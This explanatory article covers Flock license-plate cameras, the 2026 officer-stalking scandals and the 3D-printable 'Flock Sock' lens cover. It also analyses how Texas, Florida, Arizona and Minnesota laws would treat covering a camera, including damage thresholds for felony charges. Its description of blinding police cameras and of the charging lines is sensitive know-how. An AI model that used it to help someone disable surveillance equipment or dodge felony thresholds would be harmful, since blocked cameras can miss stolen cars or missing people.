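# The Flock Sock: 3D-printed covers for blocking Flock license-plate cameras

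## What are Flock cameras, and why did people turn against them?

Flock cameras are roadside automated license plate readers (ALPRs). They photograph passing vehicles, read their plates and store the results, with the time and place, in a searchable database. The company behind them, Flock Safety, started in Atlanta in 2017 and is now the dominant US supplier to police, neighborhoods and businesses. Police credit the cameras with finding stolen cars, missing people and suspects in violent crimes. In the summer of 2026, the cameras became better known for a long series of accusations that officers had used them to follow wives, girlfriends and exes. Flock's chief executive apologized in mid-August and announced new limits. That same week, word spread online of the Flock Sock, a 3D-printable cover that blocks the cameras' view.

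### From photograph to alert

The Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network* notes that Flock cameras photograph everyone who passes, unlike red-light cameras, which photograph drivers who have broken a rule. Each record contains the plate text, the date and time, the camera's location, and basic attributes of the car such as make, model and color, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026). The company adds that its readers collect no names, addresses or biometric identifiers and do not recognize faces. That is a fair description of a single record, but police can match a plate to its registered owner, and a few weeks of records for one plate can show roughly where that owner lives, works and spends the evening.

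Garrett Langley, Flock's co-founder and chief executive, explains how Flock reads license plates in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026). Ordinary character recognition extracts whatever letters and numbers it finds in a picture. Flock adds machine-learning models trained on the plate designs of all 50 states, including plates with stacked or undersized characters, and retrains them every week as designs change. The system gives each reading a confidence score.

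The record then goes into a central database that Flock runs. Police can use it in two ways, the first of which is to search past records. An older American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) paper on the company quotes Flock's pitch to police that an officer who knows a plate can pull up the vehicle's history over a chosen period and look for it across state lines. An officer with only part of a plate, or none, can search too.

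Police can also put wanted plates on a "hot list", and the system compares every new reading with it. The ACLU says that Flock also checks all plates against state police watchlists and the FBI's main criminal database, the National Crime Information Center, and that private camera owners can make their own hot lists. When a plate matches a police list, officers get an immediate alert. Langley writes that before sending an alert, the software checks both the plate and the issuing state and discards low-confidence readings, and that an officer must then confirm the plate by eye before acting.

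Data sharing makes a town's few cameras part of a national system. Flock Safety told its California customers that each agency chooses which others may search its data and can withdraw permission at any time. Thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share data this way, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

### How many there are, and whose they are

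Flock says it has more than 120,000 active cameras and contracts with more than 6,000 municipalities. The density of cameras varies a good deal. *Flock was founded in Atlanta* (Rose and Hurley, 2026) describes a commuter near Atlanta who passes under 22 cameras on a six-mile drive home.

A Flock camera may belong to a city, a business, a homeowners' association or Flock itself, and a passing driver usually cannot tell which. Flock says the data always belongs to the customer, whoever owns the camera. Private customers decide whether to let police search what their cameras record. Capelouto (2026), in *Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops from abusing its license plate cameras*, notes that these customers often work with less oversight than a police department. Sometimes even the local government cannot tell whose camera it is. In August 2026, officials in Millcreek, Utah, found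 a Flock camera on city property, could not establish who had installed it or who had access to it, and took it down.

### What police get from them

Langley describes how the company began on Police1, a news site for police. A major in the local force told him that more than 70 percent of crime involves a vehicle and that officers rarely have the plate, so Langley built a system to find it.

The figures since then come from the company itself. Langley says Flock helps solve more than one million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it helped find over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars. In an interview published the same day, he gave slightly different numbers for July: almost a thousand people and over 22,000 cars. More importantly, the totals don't distinguish cases police solved because of Flock from cases they would have solved without it.

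Individual cases are easier to judge. Duffy reported in *The tech firm that helped police find the Brown shooting suspect* that the police chief of Providence, Rhode Island, credited Flock's cameras with helping to locate the suspect in the fatal shooting at Brown University. Police also used the cameras to track and arrest a former North Carolina officer who, authorities said, had threatened a mass shooting at a Louisiana festival, though a grand jury later declined to bring charges. Politicians who want tighter rules often accept that the cameras help police fight crime. Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, called them an "incredibly effective crime-fighting tool" while imposing restrictions on them.

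### The objections

The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm that is suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, argues that storing a record of every driver's movements, and letting any officer with a login search it without a judge's approval, violates the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts government searches. Police don't need a warrant to look at a car on a public street, but the firm objects to the accumulation of these records. The Norfolk lawsuit also showed how little the system's logs could reveal about why officers used it. Officers there ran 230,000 searches over two years, and nearly a third listed the reason as "cj", "stolen" or "inv". One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason without anyone noticing.

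A second worry is that a town may buy cameras to catch car thieves and later learn that distant agencies have used them for purposes its residents oppose. In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), Langley wrote that some of Flock's public statements had been inaccurate and that the company had run limited pilots with US Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. Flock has also acknowledged to its California customers that out-of-state sharing occurred in some communities there. In Texas, according to the Institute for Justice, a woman's abusive partner asked a sheriff's deputy to look for her after she allegedly had a medication abortion, and the deputy used 83,000 Flock cameras to do so.

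Mistaken stops also turned people against the cameras. Police surrounded car journalist Joel Feder and his wife on suspicion that he had stolen the $155,000 Range Rover he was driving.

 

Feder's plate triggered the alert, not the look of the car. The Drive's *Flock Admits Failures That Put Innocent People at Risk* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles sheriff's department had entered only part of a stolen plate in the FBI database, and Feder's plate contained the same characters plus two more. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes an explanation that police sometimes have only a partial plate, so they want an alert for any reading that contains it. The officer is supposed to notice that the plates differ.

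Langley puts the error rate at fewer than 9 "human-reported errors" per million alerts. Feder writes of millions of mistakes a month but gives no source. Flock's figure is more precise, but it excludes unreported errors. It is also unclear whether a stop like Feder's would count, since the software correctly matched the characters in its search.

### Officers who searched for people they knew

Stalking did the most to turn a policy dispute into a public scandal. In early August 2026 the Washington Post reported that at least 50 police officers had been charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes, 46 of them through Flock, according to Tech Brew's *Flock’s CEO admits to an abuse problem*. Three cases from that summer illustrate the range, though no court had ruled on the allegations in any of them when the reports appeared.

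In Lufkin, Texas, an officer is under indictment on 100 felony counts for allegedly running more than 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and people in her circle. The department later disabled all of its Flock cameras. In Savannah, Georgia, the police department fired six employees, including four officers. Two of the officers face charges over roughly 400 searches each. One allegedly targeted a romantic rival, and the other an ex-girlfriend and an acquaintance. In Georgetown, Indiana, police arrested an officer who allegedly looked up his wife and a man she knew.

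Some of the cases came to light through Flock's own system and others through outsiders, which matters for the argument over safeguards. Langley told Feder (2026), in *Flock's CEO Admits Police Abuse 'Is a Problem.' Then Defends His Company*, that the cases were surfacing because Flock's system was flagging odd behavior. The Savannah department said it learned of the misuse there through Flock's voluntary audit function. In Georgetown, a Washington Post reporter spotted strange patterns in search data that had become public. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reviewed dozens of stalking cases and found that most emerged after a victim went to the police, while internal investigations uncovered only a few.

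The Institute for Justice also keeps the fullest public tally, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which listed 197 incidents in September 2026. Besides stalking, it covers wrongful stops, other personal searches and unauthorized sharing. It includes all makes of plate reader, though Flock dominates. Some entries are serious, while others are minor, such as the one for a deputy in Tift County, Georgia, who lost his access after running searches on himself. When several officers in one department get into trouble, each usually has a separate entry, and many entries record only an accusation or an open investigation.

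The tally of 197 known incidents leaves out misuse that nobody detected or that a department settled quietly. The institute says the list may be "just the tip of the iceberg", but it is also a litigant with a case to make. Neither point makes the documented incidents less real, but the tally can't be turned into a rate of abuse. Langley's defense that abuse is "incredibly low" next to a million solved cases also calls for caution, because he is comparing the abuse that people have found with a company estimate of success, and one officer in Lufkin allegedly accounts for 10,000 searches.

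### What Langley conceded

When a television interviewer asked Langley about controlling how police use the product, he replied that he did not think it was his job, Notebookcheck reported. But in the interview that Feder published on July 30, Langley said that "the abuse is a problem" and that any level of it was unacceptable.

On August 13 Langley went further, saying of one woman's account of her experience, "It kills me that she went through that," as quoted in McGraw Hill's *Flock CEO Apologizes for Cases Where Surveillance Technology Abused* (2026). His most quoted admission, "we got this one wrong", comes from an interview with Lauren Feiner, The Verge's *Flock CEO*, and referred only to a tool that makes officers enter a case code before they search. Flock had offered the tool since July 2025 but left it optional, and Langley now thought it should have been required.

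Flock's CEO maintained in a Bloomberg interview that the cameras exist to improve public safety and reduce crime. TechRadar's *Flock CEO says 'we're not Big Brother'* relayed his comments the next day.

### The August limits, and whether they took effect

The best-known change cuts the time the database keeps a record from 30 days to seven. Flock also introduced Evidence Mode, which lets detectives keep particular records longer for an active investigation. Audit Assistance, which flags abnormal searches, would become compulsory, and the system would lock out a suspicious user until an administrator had reviewed the activity. A new filter would let a city share its cameras for, say, homicide cases while refusing searches related to immigration enforcement.

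| Change | Whom it covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention by default | New police customers, who may choose a longer period | Announced August 13, 2026 |
| Audit Assistance | All police customers | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Case code for each search | All police customers, with an emergency override that triggers a review | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Filter by type of offense | Police customers that choose to use it; private customers later | Rollout from August 2026 |
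| Multi-factor login | All users | In force since early August 2026 |

The new seven-day default in the first row applies only to new law enforcement customers, as Flock Safety told its private customers on September 1. Even those new customers can opt for 30 days or longer (Tsui, 2026, *Flock Cameras Will Now Keep Your Car's Photos For 7 Days*). Existing customers keep the retention periods they already had, though much of the coverage gave the impression that Flock would now delete everyone's data after a week. More than 6,000 municipalities are already under contract, so the change reaches few existing cameras unless cities choose to adopt it.

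According to Flock's announcement, revised November 11, both compulsory checks on police searches are due by the end of 2026. The page is weak evidence of the current schedule, because it still lists a September security review as upcoming. In August, only about a third of agencies were using Audit Assistance, and no public report as of early December shows how many have switched on the two checks since then.

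Critics doubted that the checks would be enough even if every agency complied. In *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, the ACLU dismissed several of them as "retreads" of earlier measures, although it said shorter retention could be a step in the right direction. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the package "window dressing" because police officers would still decide whom to search for, and when, without a judge. An officer could still attach a genuine case number to a private search, leaving the department's own administrators to notice the misuse, although a case code is harder to fake than a search reason such as "la la la la".

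Security Management's *Clocking Flock* similarly says that many of the changes depend on customers to enforce them. Creve Coeur, Illinois, shows how that can fail. Its police chief resigned in August after allegedly using the department's cameras to monitor his ex-wife and telling other officers to track her. His deputy chief also resigned over allegations about the same woman.

Flock's leverage over such a department is that it can end the contract. *Flock CEO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Langley said in October the company had not yet dropped any customer over abuse. Customers have been quicker to leave. DeFlock, a grassroots group that opposes the readers, counted more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that canceled, suspended or rejected contracts or turned cameras off between January and mid-August.

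Politicians of both parties have since taken up the question. On August 26, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into how Flock protects the data, his office announced. Missouri Governor Kehoe then issued an executive order that requires a legitimate purpose for each search, monthly audits, and deletion of records within 30 days unless an active investigation needs them (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*). Wyoming lawmakers considered a far stricter bill that would give police three minutes to delete a record unless the plate was relevant to an investigation or a violation of the law (Lartey, 2026).

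## What is the Flock Sock, and how did it spread?

The Flock Sock is a rigid plastic sleeve that fits over a Flock camera and covers its lens. A person on the ground lifts it into place with a pole. A designer using the name SquidInk published the design on MakerWorld, a site for sharing 3D-printing files run by the printer maker Bambu Lab. SquidInk jokingly presents the cover as sun protection for the camera, but seriously claims that it comes off easily, does no damage and costs nothing to undo. Those claims are only partly true. Three technology and car sites wrote about the design between August 14 and August 22, 2026. As of early December, there is no confirmed report of anyone putting one on a camera.

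### The sunburn joke

Jalopnik's *3D-Printed Flock Sock Covers Flock Cameras To, Uh, Protect Them* has the fullest account of the listing, in which SquidInk writes that the cover shields a Flock camera from "the harmful radiation of the sun". SquidInk jokes that cities have spent tax money putting these cameras everywhere and residents have lost only "a little privacy", so the least residents can do in return is save such "valuable civil servants" from a sunburn.

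The joke works because real sun covers for cameras exist. The designer of MakerWorld's *Surveillance Camera Rain and Sun Shield* made it after finding that heat and rain left surveillance cameras looking dilapidated within six months. Another, the *Blink Camera Weather shield* listed on 3DSearch, was made for its designer's home camera on a dock in Florida. Those shields protect cameras that their owners want to keep using, whereas SquidInk used the same kind of product page for a cover that blinds somebody else's camera. Jalopnik suspects that the designer's name is a hint too, since a squid squirts ink to escape from whatever is watching it.

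SquidInk presents the cover as an alternative to ramming a camera with a car or cutting down its pole with a chainsaw. Jalopnik reads this as an attempt to steer people away from vandalism. That reading seems fair, but the comparison only makes sense to someone who already wants the camera disabled.

### How harmless is it?

SquidInk calls the cover "100% non-permanent" and says it pops off instantly, leaves no damage and costs "exactly $0 to revert". It claims the cover therefore avoids "some of the troublesome labels that Uncle Sam might stick to you". Whether easy removal would help anyone in court depends on state law, and the physical claims are also open to question.

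The first problem is that a cover printed in one common plastic may soften in the sun and mold itself to the camera, as SquidInk's own instructions warn. That makes the plastic a poor choice for a sunshade. It also undercuts the promise of instant removal, because a crew might have to pry the cover loose and could scratch the camera or knock it out of position. The designer of the Blink shield avoided the same plastic after finding that it could not withstand hot sun over time.

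SquidInk recommends a more heat-resistant material, so the warning doesn't mean that every Flock Sock would stick. But a designer who shares a file can't control what other people print it with. Nobody has published a test of a cover left on a camera through even a week of hot weather.

The claim that removal costs nothing is even weaker. Someone must notice that the camera is blocked, travel to it, reach it safely and take the cover off, even if the camera needs no new parts afterward. Jalopnik expects this to do no more than annoy a city employee, which may be right for a camera beside a quiet street. Over a busy road, the same job could require special equipment or a lane closure. Until the cover is removed, the camera can't identify a stolen car or help find a missing person, which harms people who had no part in the dispute.

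The cover could also injure people below. The person placing it has to balance a rigid object on the end of a pole, often next to moving traffic, and could drop it onto a pedestrian or a windshield. A cover that seems secure could still come off later in high wind. SquidInk's promise of no damage appears to refer to the camera, not to the safety of people below.

A Flock Sock rests on the camera and keeps blocking it after the person has left, unlike non-contact methods. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes one such protest, in which a man in Crystal, Minnesota, holds a sign in front of a camera. The sign doesn't have to touch the equipment, and it stops blocking the camera as soon as he lowers it.

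### Compared with bags, paint and foam

People were already covering the cameras by other means. Tom's Hardware's *3D-printing enthusiast creates ‘Flock Sock’ to blind controversial cameras, shares design* mentions trash bags, spray paint and insulating foam. Putting on a bag can be dangerous because the person has to reach the camera. Paint and foam can damage the camera, which can get the person into more serious trouble.

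In theory, the Flock Sock should leave the lens clean, unlike paint or foam. A plastic bag doesn't normally harm the camera either, but the person placing a Flock Sock should be able to stay on the ground. The printed cover may well be more dangerous to people below, though, because a falling bag is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Another printable tool for covering cameras was circulating on forums in July 2026. Some users complained that a crew could remove it in seconds when it took far longer to set up, while others thought it suited people who would otherwise do nothing. The same argument applies to the Flock Sock, because a cover that is easier to remove is a milder form of sabotage but also achieves less.

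Covering one camera would do little for most drivers' privacy. The commuter near Atlanta would still pass 21 others on the way home. The design probably appeals to people more as a protest than as a way to hide a car's movements.

### The $20.99 price

Jalopnik's article is unclear about what SquidInk offers. It first gives a price of $20.99 for a Flock Sock in a carbon-fiber pattern, but later says that SquidInk created a printer file, which would leave readers to make the cover themselves.

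The price most likely belongs to a printing accessory. Bambu Lab's *From Vision to Reality* explains that designers can add a bill of materials to a MakerWorld page, so that anyone who downloads the model can buy the listed items from Bambu's store with one click. MakerWorld's *Battery-Style Cover for Ring Camera*, an ordinary decorative cover for a home camera, has such a list offering Bambu's printing plastic.

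Bambu also makes a printer plate that gives objects a carbon-fiber look. The retailer 3DJake lists it at $20.85 before tax and delivery on its page *Bambu Lab 3D Effect Plate Carbon Fibre, A1, P1-Series, X1-Series*. The pattern matches and the price is within 14 cents, so there is good reason to think Jalopnik mistook the plate for the cover, though neither Jalopnik nor SquidInk has confirmed it.

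The evidence so far suggests that SquidInk is a hobbyist sharing the Flock Sock design, and there is no sign that SquidInk sells finished covers.

### Nine days of publicity

TechRadar published the earliest known press report on the Flock Sock on August 14, the day after Langley apologized and announced Flock's new limits. The article was mainly about Flock and treated the cover as a side item. In one of its summary lines, TechRadar told readers they could now print a Flock Sock "to disable cameras near you". "Disable" is too strong, since the cover blocks the camera's view but doesn't switch the camera off.

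Tom's Hardware published an article about the Flock Sock on August 16, and Jalopnik followed on August 22. Jalopnik brought up the cover again on September 5 in *Why A Florida Police Department Set Up Decoy Flock Cameras*, which is about police in Oviedo, Florida, who used a 3D-printed decoy camera to catch vandals. That article mentions the Flock Sock only to point out that the police weren't the only ones using 3D printers.

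| Date in 2026 | Outlet | Whom the article credits |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | TechRadar | "3D printing enthusiasts" |
| August 16 | Tom's Hardware | One enthusiast, SquidInk |
| August 22 | Jalopnik | One creator, SquidInk |
| September 5 | Jalopnik | One creator on MakerWorld |

Four articles on three sites show less interest than their number suggests. TechRadar and Tom's Hardware have the same publisher, Future. Frank (2026), who wrote the August article for Jalopnik, apparently found the design through other coverage, since the page's data list the source of the idea as "Other Media". Frank's account relies on the listing and ends by wishing SquidInk luck, "whoever you are", which suggests that the two had not spoken. The designer's identity is not publicly known.

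The timing helped the Flock Sock spread. Flock held its annual conference in the week of August 17, while DeFlock was running a national week of action. The organizers said more than 25,000 people had registered for it. Opposition to the cameras had also become profitable online. User Mag's *Would you pee on a Flock camera for $50?* describes influencers who saw that anti-Flock posts were trending and joined in for the money, without supporting privacy laws or the groups that had worked on the issue for years. There is no sign that SquidInk was one of them, but the trend meant there was already an audience for a printable joke with a rhyming name.

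Forum users also shared the listing, sometimes copying its sunburn text word for word. In at least one of those threads, the discussion shifted from license plates to complaints about Bambu Lab, and one user urged a boycott of MakerWorld.

### One designer or a group of activists?

SquidInk is the only creator named in any account of the Flock Sock, and no activist group is known to have commissioned, adopted or handed out the cover. TechRadar's headline credits "3D printing enthusiasts", and another version shown in search results described "activists" sharing 3D-printed Flock Socks. People did share the design by reposting it.

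DeFlock, the most obvious candidate, is unlikely to have been behind the Flock Sock. Its founder, Will Freeman, said in 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* that the group "has never called for disabling cameras or covering license plates". He described its work as mapping the readers and encouraging people to contact their representatives and attend public events. The article appeared before the week of action, and Freeman was answering police claims about DeFlock in general, not commenting on the Flock Sock. He added that some accounts had used the group's name without permission, so even a post promoting the cover under that name would prove little.

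SquidInk certainly takes a side in the listing and may be an activist as well as a hobbyist, but one person's politics don't make a campaign. The distinction matters for people who never touched a camera because, according to 404 Media, police were already trying in intelligence bulletins to link political opponents of the cameras with the people destroying them. A headline that credits "activists" with the Flock Sock encourages the same confusion.

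### Has anyone used one?

No known police report, news story or authenticated photograph shows a Flock Sock on a working camera. In early coverage, TechRadar credited its main image to Flock and MakerWorld, and Tom's Hardware credited its own to the photo agency Getty Images, so neither seems to have had a photograph of the cover in use on a street. A picture from the designer would at most show that the cover fits a camera.

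The lack of any mention of the Flock Sock in some sources means very little. Anderson's report for NPR, which drew on local news, found vandalism of Flock cameras in at least 36 states. It lists theft, sawing, deliberate crashes, paint, stickers and gunfire, but no printed covers. But it came out only a week after the first known article on the Flock Sock, and a newsroom might not count a removable cover as vandalism. The police bulletins that 404 Media obtained warned of online talk about ways to interfere with the cameras, but the ones with known dates are from July, before that first article.

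The longer period without reports since then is better evidence. No news of a Flock Sock on a camera has surfaced in more than three months, which suggests that use has been rare, if there has been any. Local reporters have followed attacks on the cameras closely, and national radio covered a man with a sign on a roof rake, so a sock on a camera would probably have made the news. A maintenance worker could still have pulled off a cover and thrown it away without telling anyone.

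No download count for the Flock Sock has appeared in public reporting, and one would not reliably show how many copies were printed. For example, 3DSearch lists the Blink weather shield with 671 downloads and 461 "makes", the site's separate count of printed copies. Even if each make came from a different person, 210 downloads led to no recorded print.

Printing can also be slow, and the genuine sun shield on MakerWorld takes eleven and a half hours. Many people who download a topical joke will never print it, and some who do will keep it on a shelf. Reporters and police officers can download the file too. A low download count would be no more conclusive, because it would miss any copies shared elsewhere.

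There is likewise no report that MakerWorld has removed the listing. On September 5, Jalopnik still referred to it as something a creator "has published" and didn't mention a takedown. This is little evidence of whether the design complies with the site's rules, and it doesn't show whether the listing is still up in December.

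## Is it a crime to cover a camera without damaging it?

In some states it is, even if the camera isn't damaged. SquidInk suggests that a cover that does no damage will spare its user serious trouble. That argument is strongest under laws that require damage, such as Florida's criminal mischief statute, and weak in Texas and Arizona, where tampering with someone's property can be a crime even if nothing breaks. Prosecutors in Texas and Florida could also seek felony charges under computer-crime laws, but they would have to stretch the wording to apply it to a covered lens. As of early December 2026, there is no known court ruling on a removable cover over a license plate reader, so the answer depends on how a court would read each state's statutes.

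Suppose someone covers a working, city-owned camera. A city worker removes the cover the next day, and the camera is unmarked and works as before. The city has paid for one trip, and the police have lost a day of license plate records.

| Law | What it punishes | Likely result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, criminal mischief | Willful and malicious injury or damage | Probably no offense |
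| Texas, criminal mischief | Damage, or tampering that causes loss or substantial inconvenience | Probably a misdemeanor |
| Arizona, criminal damage | Damage, or tampering that substantially impairs function or value | Probably a misdemeanor |
| Florida, computer crime | Disrupting the ability to transmit data | A felony, but only on a broad reading |
| Texas, electronic access interference | Interrupting access to a computer system | A felony, but only on a broad reading |
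| Minnesota, emergency communications | Interfering with or blocking police channels | Probably no offense |

### Florida: no damage, probably no mischief

In Florida, a person who "willfully and maliciously injures or damages by any means" someone else's property commits criminal mischief, according to the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025). In the example, a prosecutor would struggle to identify any damage, because the police lost a day of records but the camera itself is unharmed.

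The prosecutor could reply that "injures" must mean something more than "damages", and that a covered camera is injured for as long as the cover stays on. That reading seems strained, because the statute's examples are graffiti and "other acts of vandalism", which normally leave something to clean or repair. In the same section, Florida lawmakers also made it a misdemeanor to project an image onto a building without the owner's written consent, even if it causes no damage, but they wrote no such rule for covering a camera.

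Another clause makes criminal mischief a third-degree felony when it interrupts a business operation or a public service and restoring it costs $1,000 or more in labor and supplies. The clause only sets the grade of the offense, so the prosecutor still has to prove injury or damage first. Taking off a cover would also rarely cost that much unless the crew had to close a road.

### Texas and Arizona: tampering is enough

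Section 28.03 of the Texas *Penal Code* covers both damage and tampering that "causes pecuniary loss or substantial inconvenience to the owner or a third person", even if nothing breaks. In the example, the city has lost an employee's time and the police have lost a day's records, so SquidInk's promise that the cover comes off cleanly is not a defense.

The defense would probably argue about the word "substantial", which the chapter doesn't define. One short trip by one worker may not be enough. A missed alert would be much stronger evidence. *Law enforcement agencies report widespread ALPR vandalism* (Walsh, 2026) quotes Flock spokeswoman Courtney Terlecki as saying that when a camera goes offline "an investigative lead can disappear". That is true in general, but a prosecutor would do better to show what the covered camera missed that day.

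If the prosecutor can prove only inconvenience, the offense is a Class C misdemeanor, the lowest grade in Texas, which carries a fine but no jail. A provable financial loss of $100 or more raises it to Class B. Sending a technician to remove the cover could plausibly cost that much. A 2024 copy of Flock Safety's *Reinstall Fee Schedule* lists $350 for moving a plate reader on an existing pole, including labor and materials, though removing a cover should be a smaller job.

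The Texas rules for measuring loss could work against a person who did no damage. The loss is the market value of destroyed property or the cost of repairing damaged property, but there is no rule for property that is neither. When the listed rules can't produce a figure, Texas law treats the loss as more than $750 but less than $2,500, which makes the offense a Class A misdemeanor with up to a year in jail. A prosecutor could try to apply that default to an undamaged camera. The defense would answer that the default doesn't apply because the city knows what it paid its worker. The defense's reading is more sensible, but the text also permits the prosecutor's.

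A camera's location can also matter. In Texas, tampering with a traffic signal, or with "any item attached to" one, can be a third-degree felony. The Texas Legislature gave aluminum, bronze and copper wiring as examples, which suggests it was thinking of metal thieves. But the literal definition could include a plate reader attached to a traffic signal.

Arizona's law fits the example most closely. The Arizona Legislature's *13-1602. Criminal damage; classification* includes recklessly tampering with another person's property "so as substantially to impair its function or value". Blocking a license plate reader's view removes nearly all of its function. The statute sets no minimum time, though the defense could argue that one day is too short to count.

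The grade of the Arizona offense depends on the amount of damage. Covering the camera without damaging it would be a class 2 misdemeanor, which is a fairly low grade but still a crime. Justia's *2024 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2024) defines damage unusually broadly, as "any physical or visual impairment of any surface". A scratch on the housing would qualify even if it didn't affect the pictures.

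Tampering in Arizona doesn't seem to require touching the camera. The Arizona Legislature's *13-1601. Definitions* defines it as "any act of interference", which could include holding up a sign, as the protester whom Anderson met in Minnesota does. Texas's mischief chapter doesn't define the word. In everyday use, tampering with something means handling it, so blocking a camera without touching it is easier to defend in Texas than putting a cover on it.

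Some states have laws specifically about cameras. According to Moritz's *Is it Illegal to Interfere With Flock Cameras?*, tampering with a crime camera in Louisiana can bring up to two years in jail and a $2,000 fine, and the legal definition includes "any camera or license plate reader" installed to observe or deter crime. A prosecutor there would not need to argue that the camera is a computer or a public service. Moritz says most states have a law against damaging or interfering with surveillance cameras, but cites only Louisiana's.

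### Is a covered camera a disrupted computer?

A Flock camera is also a networked computer, and computer-crime laws often carry heavier penalties than mischief laws. Of the laws considered here, Florida's poses the greatest legal risk. The Florida Senate's text makes it a felony to knowingly and without authorization disrupt or deny "the ability to transmit data to or from an authorized user" of a computer or electronic device. The basic offense is a third-degree felony, but it becomes a second-degree felony if the act interrupts or impairs "a governmental operation", which could well include police use of a city camera.

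The answer then depends on the meaning of "ability". A covered camera still has power and a connection, and it can still send a picture of the inside of a plastic sleeve. On that reading, covering the camera doesn't disrupt its ability to transmit. A prosecutor would say that the authorized users are police officers who want images of license plates, and that they are no longer getting any. The first reading is closer to the wording. Cutting the camera's cable would be much easier to prosecute.

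The same Florida law makes it a misdemeanor to modify computer equipment without authorization. A prosecutor who thinks the felony would be too hard to prove might try this charge instead, but a removable cover, like a lens cap, hardly modifies the camera.

Relying on SquidInk's argument is therefore risky in Florida, even though the state's mischief law is the most favorable of the three. A person could have a good defense to mischief and still face a felony charge under the computer law. 404 Media's *man charged with 3 felonies for breaking 3d printed decoy flock camera* (2026) reported that police in Oviedo have already brought both kinds of charge against one man, though over a broken decoy camera.

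Minnesota's law on emergency communications fits camera covering less well. *Minnesota Statutes 2024* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes) makes it a felony to interfere with or block a police radio frequency or channel, or an "official cellular telephone communication" of a police agency. The person must know, or have reason to know, that this risks obstructing official communications. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

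A plastic cover blocks light but leaves the camera's radio link working. According to Walsh, prosecutors in Rice County, Minnesota, charged this felony over a Flock camera, but they accuse the defendant of stealing it. The charge makes more sense for a theft, because a stolen camera can't send anything to the police. Even so, the court would have to accept that a camera uploading pictures is using a police channel or making an official cellular telephone communication.

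### The Texas felony theory

Blocking a camera's lens could be a felony in Texas, according to Walter Reaves, a criminal defense lawyer there. On the website of his firm, Reaves Legal, he writes that section 33.02 of the Texas Penal Code prohibits interrupting or suspending access to a computer system, and that painting over a camera "or otherwise" blocking it could do this. He says the offense is a third-degree felony whatever the circumstances, which in Texas carries two to ten years in prison. If he is right, putting a removable plastic cover on a camera could bring a heavier sentence than smashing it.

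He has the wrong section. Section 33.02 of the Texas *Penal Code* punishes a person who "knowingly accesses" a computer without the owner's consent. The basic offense is a Class B misdemeanor, but it becomes a state jail felony, the lowest felony grade in Texas, if the government owns the computer. Putting plastic over a lens isn't access in any ordinary sense. A prosecutor might cite the word "approach", which begins the legal definition, but taking it literally would make it a crime to walk up to a stranger's laptop, and the rest of the definition is about using a computer or its data.

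Reaves is referring to section 33.022, which covers a person who "intentionally interrupts or suspends access to a computer system or computer network". That offense is a third-degree felony regardless of the amount of loss, so he is right about how serious it would be.

Whether the law applies to a blocked lens is much less certain. The prosecution's best argument rests on two definitions. Texas counts "input" facilities as part of a computer, and a camera takes in pictures through its lens and sensor. Texas also defines access to include making use of "any resource" of a computer. Police can't use the lens while it is covered, so the person who covered it has arguably suspended police access.

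But officers can still log in, search older records and open whatever the camera is sending, so they have lost the view but not access to the system. The Texas Legislature also included the broader phrase "interruption of computer services" in its definition of harm, but left it out of section 33.022. And if blocking the view were enough, a driver who deliberately parked a tall truck in front of a Flock camera would be committing a felony, which lawmakers are unlikely to have intended.

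Reaves says the only arrest he had seen was for this offense, but he doesn't identify the case or describe what the person did. An arrest would show only that police were willing to act on the theory. No court is publicly known to have accepted it, although a trial judge's unpublished ruling could easily go unnoticed.

In Texas, criminal mischief is also a state jail felony when it interrupts "public communications" or another "public service" and the loss is below $30,000. The law limits "public service" to services that three state regulators oversee, mainly utilities, and to those "enfranchised" by the state or a local government. A city's contract with Flock probably isn't a franchise of that kind.

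### When the camera has to be replaced

The argument from reversibility also assumes that the cover comes off cleanly. If it softens in the heat and sticks, and the camera breaks when a crew tries to pry the cover loose, the seriousness of the charge depends on the amount of the loss.

A new camera costs about $800, plus $50 for cables, police in Faribault, Minnesota, told Walsh. A contract document from the City of Everett, Washington, lists the same camera price. Jalopnik's *flock camera vandalism costs local governments* also reports that price from a Houston-area contract, which adds $500 for a standard pole and $2,000 for an advanced one.

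In Texas, an $800 loss is a Class A misdemeanor, which starts at $750. A felony starts at $2,500, so the city would need another $1,700 in costs to reach it. A worker's wages for an afternoon would add far less than that, but a lane closure with a traffic-control crew might be enough. Reaves expects prosecutors to count installation, traffic control and system testing as well as the equipment. The felony threshold is lower in the other two states.

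| Loss | Texas | Florida | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80, for a minor repair | Class C misdemeanor | Second-degree misdemeanor | Class 2 misdemeanor |
| $800, for the camera | Class A misdemeanor | First-degree misdemeanor | Class 1 misdemeanor |
| $1,300, with a standard pole | Class A misdemeanor | Third-degree felony | Class 6 felony |
| $2,800, with an advanced pole | State jail felony | Third-degree felony | Class 5 felony |

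A cover is unlikely to bring down a pole, so the last two rows are more realistic if read as the cost of a camera plus labor. In Florida and Arizona, just $200 of labor on top of the camera would make the offense a felony. Texas prosecutors can also add up the losses from several cameras if the acts belong to one scheme. Three ruined cameras would total $2,400, just short of a felony, and a fourth would raise the total to $3,200.

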